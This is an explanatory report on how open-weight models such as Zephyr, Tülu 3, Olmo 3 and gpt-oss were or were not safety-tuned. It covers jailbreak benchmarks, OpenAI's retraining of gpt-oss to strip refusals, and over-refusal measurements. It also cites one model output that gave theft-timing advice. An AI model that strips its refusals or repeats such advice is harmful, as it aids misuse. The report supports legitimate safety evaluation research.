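- If one answer refuses and the judge marks it down as unhelpful, DPO makes that refusal less likely.
- If one answer refuses and the judge prefers it, DPO makes the refusal more likely.

Only the last kind of pair directly trains the model to refuse. Swapping the labels in the worked example changes the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 and the loss from 0.47 to 0.97, so the same formula trains the model in the opposite direction. A model trained without any pairs in which a refusal was preferred could still refuse sometimes, because of its earlier training or as a side effect, but DPO would not have directly trained it to do so.

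UltraFeedback gave Zephyr little training in refusing harmful requests. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data could still produce toxic or unethical text when provoked. GPT-4 rated the answers on four criteria, including helpfulness, but none of them measured harm avoidance. The answers could include a refusal from Llama 2-Chat, but it would be preferred only if it scored best on those criteria.

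Sample answers that Tunstall and colleagues published show the preferences that Zephyr did inherit. When asked for a roast, the version with only supervised training listed insults, while the version after DPO offered constructive criticism. Both versions wrote a scam text message when asked, though the version after DPO added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. DPO had made the model more polite but had not taught it to decline. The researchers thought adding red-teaming prompts to the DPO data would probably make the model safer.

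### Whether to leave refusals out

Hugging Face warns in the model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights, that it neither trained Zephyr on safety preferences nor added a filter, and that the model can produce problematic text. The company also reports that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. The card gives no separate score for this change, so it is unclear how much it helped.

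One argument for leaving out safety training is that Zephyr was an experiment. Hugging Face explains in a later guide to training models, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), that it trained Zephyr to show that DPO works at scale. Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO only on models with up to 6 billion parameters and on fairly narrow tasks. Training for safety at the same time would have made it harder to tell how much DPO improved the model's ordinary answers.

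Deployers also want different limits. A tutor for young children should avoid subjects that a crime novelist needs help with, and a model with few refusals is a simple starting point for both. Over-refusal is annoying to remove, as the team found with UltraChat's stock phrases. Releasing Zephyr probably also added little risk, because Mistral 7B was already public and Zephyr was a modest model even by the standards of 2023.

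The main argument against leaving safety to deployers is that it only works if they do it. Zephyr was a chat model that could answer questions as soon as someone ran it, so many users had no reason to train it further. Its MIT licence allows nearly any use, including in commercial products. Another version of the card, Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, adds that the model "should only be used for educational and research purposes", but the main version lacks this sentence. A warning in a card also doesn't help people who use the model through someone else's website.

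The evidence that Zephyr became more helpful is also one-sided. MT-Bench scores how well a model answers ordinary questions, so it can measure the benefit of removing cautious phrases but hardly any of the harm. A fair comparison would have included harmful requests.

Zephyr seems defensible as an experiment with a clear warning, but it is harder to defend as a default for other developers, and Hugging Face also published the recipe for them to copy.

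### The Alignment Handbook and a written constitution

The team released Zephyr's code and training instructions as the Alignment Handbook, so that others could repeat the work or substitute their own data. By the end of January 2024, Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page offered five models. One came from an experiment in which safety was a target, and the other four reproduced stages of the Zephyr recipe, in which it was not.

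Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes this experiment, which adapted Anthropic's constitutional AI method. A developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. The developer also needs a set of prompts, but no human ratings.

Hugging Face used Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model with few safeguards, to generate training data from about 42,600 prompts in a public Anthropic dataset. People had written many of these prompts to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, criticised it according to a principle, and revised it. Half of the results became supervised training examples with the revised answer, and the other half became preference pairs that ranked the revised answer above the original. These pairs directly rewarded declining, which UltraFeedback had mostly not done.

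The company then trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and the new data, and compared it with a baseline trained without constitutional data. The safety test used ten harmful prompts. Hugging Face repeated it with an instruction to behave safely, with a well-known jailbreak (text meant to stop a model from refusing), and with both. The table gives the number of prompts for which each model avoided undesirable content.

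| Model | Prompt alone | With safety instruction | With jailbreak | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional data, supervised training and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional data, supervised training only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline, supervised training and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The constitutional data made a large difference, but DPO added nothing to supervised training in this test. The baseline handled half the plain prompts safely, perhaps because it had learned some caution from GPT-3.5 Turbo's dialogues. Ten prompts is a very small sample, and Hugging Face calls this part of the evaluation "vibes based".

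The model didn't seem to become less helpful. When Hugging Face added 15% of the constitutional data to supervised training, the MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38, possibly because Mistral 7B Instruct wrote good answers in general. Scores varied more after DPO, but the company found no evidence of a significant loss. This weakens the case for leaving refusals out of Zephyr, since Hugging Face had added them to the same base model within four months with little apparent loss of helpfulness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because neither MT-Bench nor the ten prompts would reveal much over-refusal.

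Constitutional AI changes the source of a model's inherited preferences. The developer chooses the principles, but the model that applies them can misapply them or miss a problem. Hugging Face found that the model sometimes failed to flag harmful answers, and that small models often needed worked examples or a clean-up of their output. The company also rewrote two principles to produce sarcastic refusals. One resulting answer mocked a would-be shoplifter and then recommended a time of day for the theft. Training on that answer would teach the model both the sarcasm and the bad advice.

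In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Menke and Tan tested self-criticism on four small models whose refusals had been removed. Self-criticism substantially reduced harm in the two models based on Llama, but the other two had trouble recognising harm.

Other people could reuse the recipe with few resources. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros (2025) followed it for a course project comparing different constitutions, working four to five hours a week for a month. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, another small project, used only 3,000 of the harmful prompts for each training stage and mixed in 800 examples each from UltraChat and UltraFeedback. In both projects, the people doing the training chose to make safety a target.

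### SmolLM3

Hugging Face did not make constitutional training a standard part of its own models. In July 2025 it released SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, which it pre-trained on 384 chips over 24 days. Hugging Face's announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), lists the abilities it tracked during supervised training: maths, code, general reasoning, following instructions and using several languages. The list does not include safety, and the announcement reports no safety test of the finished model.

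For preference training, Hugging Face used Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that it found more stable. Some of the preference data came from Tülu 3, a public collection from Ai2. For the mode in which SmolLM3 reasons at length before answering, Hugging Face made its own pairs without a judge. It used answers from Qwen3-32B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the preferred ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones.

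This is even cheaper than asking GPT-4 for scores, and it works if the larger model's answers are usually better. But SmolLM3 also learns whatever else distinguishes the two Qwen models. If the larger one refuses a harmful request and the smaller one complies, training on the pair rewards refusing. If both comply, it rewards the larger model's way of complying. Alibaba's decisions about safety can therefore affect SmolLM3 even if no one at Hugging Face chose them.

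The model did worse on very long texts after preference training, so as a last step Hugging Face merged it with a version from before supervised training, averaging their weights with 90% on the tuned model and 10% on the earlier one. This restored the ability to handle long texts. The earlier version had no chat or preference training, so merging it in might also have weakened refusals, but Hugging Face reports no measurements of this.

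Hugging Face also left the filtering of training data to others. In a transparency report that follows a European Union template, the company says that it used only public datasets and that each dataset's maintainers decide what to filter out. Many maintainers select for educational text, which makes illegal content less likely but is not a safety measure designed for this model.

Hugging Face's training guide lists safety and governance as one of three reasons for a business to build its own model, for example if a regulator wants to know exactly what went into it. As of July 2026, SmolLM3 was the latest language model on the release list of Hugging Face's small-model team.

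### TRL and the choice of training data

Hugging Face's largest influence on safety tuning probably comes through TRL, the software library the team used to train Zephyr. *TRL v1.0* (Hugging Face, March 2026) reports that the library offers more than 75 post-training methods and is downloaded 3 million times a month. Hugging Face also counts more than 130,000 public models on the Hub that were trained with TRL. Other popular training tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on TRL.

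TRL works equally well for adding refusals and for tuning a cooking assistant. Users supply the data, so they decide whether to train for safety. Qi and colleagues had suggested that such software add safety examples by default, but the announcement of TRL v1.0 mentions no plan to do so. Hugging Face does plan automatic warnings during training, for problems such as unused memory and reward functions that give every answer nearly the same score. A reminder to retest the model's refusals would fit the same system and take almost no work to add.

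The methods in TRL have also moved away from preference data. Hugging Face describes a shift from RLHF with a reward model to DPO, and then to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer. A program can check whether a sum is correct or code runs, but it usually can't decide whether a model should answer a question about medicines. Developers who want good refusals therefore still need judgments from people or other models.

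By August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* had a stable tool for a more direct form of distillation than Zephyr's. It trains a small model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas Zephyr learned from finished text and scores. A small model trained this way may copy the larger model's refusals more closely, but only if the training prompts include requests that the larger model refuses.

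## OpenAssistant, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: safety training on public data

Zephyr's preference data came from GPT-4, a company's model. Six months before Zephyr, the volunteer project OpenAssistant had published human feedback from more than 13,500 contributors. Ai2 later published all of its safety tuning, including the data, with Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025. Anyone can repeat or change that tuning, and Tülu 3 compared well with open-weight models of similar size. The community has had less success in supplying the judgments behind the tuning. Companies' models wrote many of the answers Ai2 used for training and largely determined which answers its models learned to prefer.

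### Feedback from volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project split the work into short tasks on a website. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others continued the conversation as the user. Volunteers also labelled messages for spam and quality, and ranked replies to the same prompt.

Several people ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. All three volunteers put A and B above C, so the method settles those comparisons first. It then puts A above B, by two votes to one. If a weaker majority would contradict the order so far, the method discards it.

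OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers much preferred asking questions to answering them, so the project had to hold a lottery for new prompts. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got past the opening prompt, and only 10,968 were complete.

OpenAssistant surveyed its contributors through its Discord chat server. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and probably the keener ones, so the figures for all volunteers could be quite different. Points and leaderboards encouraged a small number of heavy users to contribute a large share of the data, so their tastes count for more in the rankings. Spanish is the most common language in the data after English because well-known figures in Spanish-language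 machine learning publicised the project.

The guidelines probably shaped the preferences at least as much as the volunteers' backgrounds did. Volunteers were supposed to rank replies by accuracy and helpfulness first, and to mark down any that lacked adequate warnings. On risky subjects, the assistant was usually meant to explain the danger and let the user decide, but it was meant to decline illegal or highly inappropriate requests. Volunteers were also told not to write prompts that the assistant could only refuse. This spared them some unpleasant work but left the dataset with few examples that teach a model when to refuse.

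Kilcher and colleagues used the data to tune several models, which they recommended for academic research only. None of the four benchmarks in their main comparison measures refusals. RLHF helped less consistently than they had hoped. It raised a 30-billion-parameter model's rating on a chat benchmark from 979 to 1,068, but lowered its coding score from 0.20 to 0.15. They suspect that part of the problem was that the reward model was trained on replies written by people but then scored replies written by a model. Meta had avoided this with Llama 2-Chat by having annotators compare answers from the latest version of the model.

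Some volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT instead of writing their own replies. Moderators searched for telltale phrases and banned the volunteers they caught, but Kilcher and colleagues concede that some ChatGPT text probably remains.

OpenAssistant's prompts have stayed in use longer than its answers. Ai2 included 7,132 of its prompts in the 939,344 used for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning. Ai2 used a similar number in Olmo 3, but had DeepSeek's R1 model write new answers.

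### How Tülu 3 learned to refuse

Tülu 3 is a tuning recipe that Ai2 applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The tuning is completely public, but the models are not fully open because Meta never published Llama 3.1's pre-training data.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained the models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, a version of DPO that corrects for the length of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. About 12% of the prompts in the supervised stage came from three public safety datasets, all of which grew out of earlier work by members of the same team:

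- CoCoNot (10,983 prompts) covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. Some are unsafe. Others lack necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, have no knowable answer, or treat the model as a person.
- WildJailbreak (50,000 prompts) contains direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that resemble them.
- WildGuardMix (50,000 prompts) also mixes harmful and harmless requests. Some are synthetic, and others come from annotators or from real conversations with chatbots. A weaker model had written the original answers, so Ai2 had GPT-4o write new ones.

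The harmless prompts are meant to prevent over-refusal. If the word "kill" appears only in training prompts that a model should refuse, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Training on both kinds of prompt teaches the model to use the rest of the prompt. Lambert and colleagues report that such contrasting examples, including those in CoCoNot, helped stop their models from refusing safe requests.

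They also measured how the safety data affected other abilities. When they left it out of the supervised stage for the 8-billion-parameter model, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other scores hardly changed: general knowledge went from 62.1 to 62.0, school maths from 76.2 to 76.9, and instruction following from 72.8 to 71.0. This is better evidence than Hugging Face had when it left safety out of Zephyr, and it suggests that a developer can add refusals without making a model noticeably worse at other tasks.

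### Tülu 3's safety scores

The safety score averages six tests, and a classifier decides whether each answer is a refusal. HarmBench consists of harmful requests. Do-Anything-Now wraps harmful requests in jailbreaks that people have shared online. XSTest combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, and measures how often the model correctly refuses or answers. Higher scores are better on all the tests.

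| Model | HarmBench | Do-Anything-Now | XSTest | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 98.4 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 94.4 | 69.7 | 92.4 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 94.7 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82.8 | 45.0 | 92.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 84.1 | 61.7 | 91.8 | 75.0 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 53.4 | 16.0 | 85.6 | 56.2 |

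The final Tülu 3 model refused more harmful requests than these rivals, and there is no sign that it was more prone to over-refusal. Its XSTest score means about 30 wrong choices out of 450, but doesn't separate refusals of safe prompts from answers to unsafe ones. Even if every error was a wrongful refusal, the model refused at most 12% of the safe prompts, down from a limit of about 17% after supervised fine-tuning. It also became less strict on the other tests after that stage, so the improvement on XSTest probably came from fewer wrongful refusals.

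The average somewhat overstates how safe Tülu 3 is, because two of the six tests come from the same projects as its training data, and Ai2 did not keep a safety test aside until the end, as it did for other skills. With 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 still had the best final average, 88.3, against 87.0 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. But on the Do-Anything-Now test it scored only 67.7, while Llama scored 80.0 and Qwen 93.3. At 405 billion parameters, Tülu 3 averaged 86.7 and Meta's own chat version of Llama averaged 86.8.

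Safety was highest after supervised fine-tuning at all three sizes. The preference data probably explains the drop during DPO. GPT-4o scored answers on UltraFeedback's four criteria, none of which covers harm. Many of the prompts came from the safety datasets, but an answer that complied with a jailbreak could still score higher than a refusal. The last stage rewarded only correct maths and precise instruction following, so no reward pushed the model back towards refusing.

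### Olmo 3 and its successors

For Olmo 3, Ai2 also trained the base models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and published the pre-training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main chat versions. Instruct answers directly, and Think writes out its reasoning first. Think goes through the same three training stages as Tülu 3.

Most of Olmo 3's safety prompts come from Tülu 3, but they make up only about 4% of the supervised data because Olmo 3 has far more maths and code. DeepSeek R1 generated the reasoning and the answers. For DPO, Ai2 paired answers from a large and a tiny Qwen model, as Hugging Face had done for SmolLM3. About 6% of the DPO prompts came from the safety datasets. The final stage covered maths, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

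| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, after supervised fine-tuning | 64.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, after DPO | 65.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, final | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B version | 63.6 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 88.5 |

The first Olmo 3 Think was therefore about average for its size. So was the 7-billion-parameter version, which scored 70.7 against 68.3 for Qwen 3 8B, though two other open reasoning models scored only about 30. These scores aren't directly comparable with Tülu 3's because Ai2 had changed its test suite. Still, largely the same safety prompts produced very different scores, in the nineties after supervised fine-tuning with GPT-4o's help and in the sixties with R1's answers. The smaller share of safety data and the switch to written-out reasoning may also have contributed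 to the difference.

The safety gain in Olmo 3.1, released three weeks later, is harder to explain. Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, and the safety score rose by almost 15 points. In their discussion of the results, Ettinger and colleagues credit the extra training with gains in maths, reasoning and instruction following, but don't mention safety. One possible cause is that a third of the chat prompts in that stage came from Tülu 3's supervised data, which includes refusals. The model may also have become more cautious in general. A single safety score doesn't show whether the model got better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more harmless ones.

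Ai2's newest releases don't continue this line of safety tuning. Olmicro, which Ai2 announced on 30 November 2026, consists of base models only. A day later, Ai2 released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which it trained entirely in simulated search environments, according to its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

### Tracing a behaviour and rerunning the training

An outsider with only the weights can't tell what made a model vulnerable to jailbreaks, or go back to a version from before the weakness appeared. Because Tülu 3's data and intermediate models are public, outsiders can look for the cause of its falling score on Do-Anything-Now and return to an earlier version.

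Ai2 published the 8-billion-parameter model after each training stage. Tests of those versions show that the model lost 19 of the 26 points during DPO. A researcher can then search the preference data for jailbreak prompts and see which answers GPT-4o scored higher. If compliant answers often scored higher, the researcher can remove those pairs or judge them again with a criterion for harm. The researcher then reruns DPO from the supervised version and repeats all the tests, including XSTest to check for over-refusal.

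This is cheap. DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $160 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The final stage took another 65 hours on the same number of chips, which adds about $1,040. Someone who disagrees with Ai2's preferences altogether can use the same procedure. For instance, a hospital could reward frank answers about drug doses while a school could penalize them, and each could see exactly what it had changed.

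Reproducibility also makes safety claims easier to check. A model can score well on a safety test because its training data contained the test questions. Lambert and colleagues searched their training data for overlaps with their tests, and removed 5.4% of one large set of real conversations because it overlapped with the safety tests. Anyone can repeat that search on the published data. Outsiders can't do this when a model's tuning data is private, so they have to rely on the developer's claims.

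Finding a training example that resembles a bad answer doesn't prove that the example caused it. Proving that requires training again without the example, and even then chance can affect the result. When Lambert and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model with three random starting points, its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A repair that changes a score by a point or two therefore needs several runs to confirm that it worked.

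Some behaviours also start before safety tuning. Ai2 deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training. An outsider can look for a behaviour's cause in that base training for Olmo 3, but not for Tülu 3, whose base model came from Meta. Testing a suspected cause by retraining the full model would be expensive. The first 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Even the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 would cost about $226,000 at the same rate. Most outsiders would have to work with smaller models or study the versions that Ai2 saved during training.

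A published recipe saves its users from having to find out for themselves what works. Ai2's *omai compute now live* gives an internal estimate that, in some cases, exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort and the final model takes the rest.

Publishing safety training data also helps people who want to misuse a model, because they can look for subjects that the data covers poorly. This probably adds little risk for a model with public weights, because anyone who has the weights can already test the model as often as they like, or retrain it.

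### Who supplies the judgments

Ai2 chose GPT-4o as a judge partly because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. Lambert and colleagues had five models judge the same 10,000 sets of answers and trained a model on each set of judgments. The model trained on GPT-4o's judgments averaged 57.3 across all tests and 62.7 on safety, nearly the same as the 57.2 and 62.8 achieved with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B as judge.

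Olmo 3 relies mainly on open-weight models instead. That makes its data easier to regenerate, because DeepSeek can't withdraw copies of R1 the way OpenAI can retire a version of GPT-4o, but it doesn't make the preferences any more the community's own. Ai2 clearly knew that a model's answers can carry its maker's views, because it removed examples whose reasoning excessively reflected Chinese political values. However, a filter like that catches only what someone thought to look for, and a slightly wrong idea of which medical questions are dangerous would be much harder to spot.

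Replacing these models with people would take a lot of work. The preference data for the smallest Tülu 3 model contains 271,409 pairs. At two minutes per pair, one person would need about 9,000 hours to judge them all, or roughly five years of full-time work. OpenAssistant shows that volunteers will give that much time, but also that they prefer some tasks to others. Judging thousands of answers about weapons or abuse is unlikely to be popular, and some of it requires expert knowledge.

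A more realistic plan might be to use people only where their judgment matters most. Volunteers or paid experts could write the criteria and decide the borderline cases, and a model could apply those criteria to the rest. That would take far less than five years of work and still leave the main decisions about refusals to people.

### Learning from users and correcting old copies

Ai2 can't see what people ask its models when they run them on their own machines, but it has a public demo and hears from some users. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the larger Instruct model in the 3.1 release as filling a gap users had asked about.

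Public chat logs partly make up for the conversations that Ai2 can't see. Tülu 3's training data includes 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Olmo 3 draws on a newer version with 4.8 million conversations. These logs record what people asked other companies' models, so Ai2 can't use them to find failures specific to Olmo. The logs also have heavy users. In a sample of 57,819 chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues found that four characters from a single visual novel appeared between 957 and 1,284 times each. Ai2 limited each character to ten appearances. Otherwise, a few role-players would have had an outsized influence on the model, much as OpenAssistant's most active volunteers had on its rankings.

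Ai2 also cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who still runs the first Olmo 3 Think 32B has a model that scores 68.8 on safety, although a version that scores 83.6 has been available since December 2025. Some organisations choose Olmo because they can run it themselves. Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, picked Olmo 3 for AI that organisations run on their own machines, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026). Whoever runs those machines has to notice a new version, test it and install it.

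Publishing the data makes a correction easier to adopt. Suppose Ai2 finds that Olmo gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines. If it published only new weights, someone who had retrained the old model would have to start again from the new one. That person could instead add the examples that fixed the problem to their own training data, check that they work, and keep the rest of the model as it is, if Ai2 published those examples too. Other developers could use the same examples in models unrelated to Olmo.

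## gpt-oss: OpenAI tests the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained both to refuse harmful requests, but it assumed that determined attackers would undo that training. So before the release, it retrained the larger model to find out how dangerous it could become without refusals and with extra skill in biology and hacking. Partly because of the results, the company concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk. A developer can learn much more from a test like this than from a test of refusals, but the results go out of date, and in this case the conclusion depends on thresholds that OpenAI has not published.

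### Why OpenAI looked past refusals

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the release needed more safety tests, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. In tests, gpt-oss refused prohibited requests and resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models.

Developers of open-weight models usually report results of this kind. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that such tests cover only the model as released, whereas an attacker can change it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore also asks whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in dangerous areas of biology.

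High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI was already treating one model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but it hosted that model rather than releasing its weights.

### The simulated attacker

OpenAI imagined a technically skilled team with specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI played this role using its own best training tools. It made one version that almost never refused requests and others that it also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It kept all of them private. It didn't retrain the model for AI self-improvement, the framework's third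 category, because gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category.

The researchers then compared these versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Results in biology and hacking

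| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Above | Below | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Below the experts' consensus | One point above | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
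| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

On the long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' 20%. The released model's score therefore gave no measure of its knowledge, which is why OpenAI didn't want to rely on that model's scores.

The protocol tests, which require a model to work out why an experiment failed, were more reassuring because every model did worse than the experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests, in which the retrained gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

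OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving them had no clear effect. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini with its refusals similarly removed, though o4-mini was trained on the full amount.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's. It used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, leaving it three points below o3's by OpenAI's count. No model succeeded without help in five simulated networks that required a chain of attacks.

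Removing refusals made no difference to gpt-oss's hacking performance, because the model had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

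OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area.

### What the outside reviewers could check

Before OpenAI ran the final experiments, it showed the method to SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Among other changes, it added the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have seen in training.

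METR (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted only suggestions from the review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether it should publish the weights. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the research paper, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

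METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. The earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, all but the one on published lab protocols. Whether a model counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on one test. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI first described its decision as "holistic" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. The published scores support the claim that gpt-oss was, overall, no more dangerous than o3, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High.

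### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and then the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

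OpenAI's case for gpt-oss can be set out like this:

1. Even after skilled and expensive retraining, gpt-oss stays below High in biology and hacking.
2. Attackers can already download models that are about as useful to them in biology.
3. So publishing gpt-oss would add little to the harm that attackers can do.
4. Publishing it would bring substantial benefits to developers and researchers.
5. OpenAI can therefore reasonably publish it.

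The evidence that other models were about as useful is decent but uneven. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but OpenAI had not retrained the other models. Wallace and colleagues argue that most differences in setup favoured gpt-oss, so the true gap was probably smaller. When they compared the models without retraining or web browsing, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. The unpublished protocols were an exception, and they accept that the release may have added a little new capability in biology.

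Biology and hacking scores also miss some of the ways a release can add risk. Wallace and colleagues mention that a model might be easier to retrain than its rivals or make fewer things up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. gpt-oss could pose this risk because OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to those it used for its closed model o3.

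### Each release raises the baseline

The baseline rose while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio had compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model, and found gpt-oss generally better. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

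Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 40. If every developer is willing to publish a model up to 3 points better than the best existing one, the seventh release can score 61, even though no release beat the previous best by more than 3 points.

OpenAI recognises this problem. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could bring open models to High or beyond, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The first premise matters so much because a fixed limit would eventually stop the series, however small the steps. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's limit is fixed, because they can't see it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

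It can also be hard to agree on the baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that comparing marginal risk requires agreement on what attackers could do without the new model. A hosted model that refuses only sometimes is a stronger baseline for attackers who are better at evading its safeguards.

Models have become much better at hacking since gpt-oss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models but was still well behind the leading American models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the hosted model Astra had reached Critical,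 the level above High. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

If the gap of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model could match Astra in the first half of 2027, though Kimi K3's results suggest it may take longer. That model's developer could no longer argue that it was below High, but could still argue that slightly weaker models were already public. Comparing a new model with those already public therefore offers little protection by itself.

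### Whether a developer's test sets an upper limit

Eric Wallace, who led the research, said it aimed to estimate "a rough 'upper bound'" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI probably came close to what most attackers could have managed in 2025. Few of them have its training tools or staff. OpenAI also tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points.

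Still, it isn't a strict limit. OpenAI notes that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that their training data were fairly small and incomplete, that they used simple tools, and that they did not try to restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. Most of their biology tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones.

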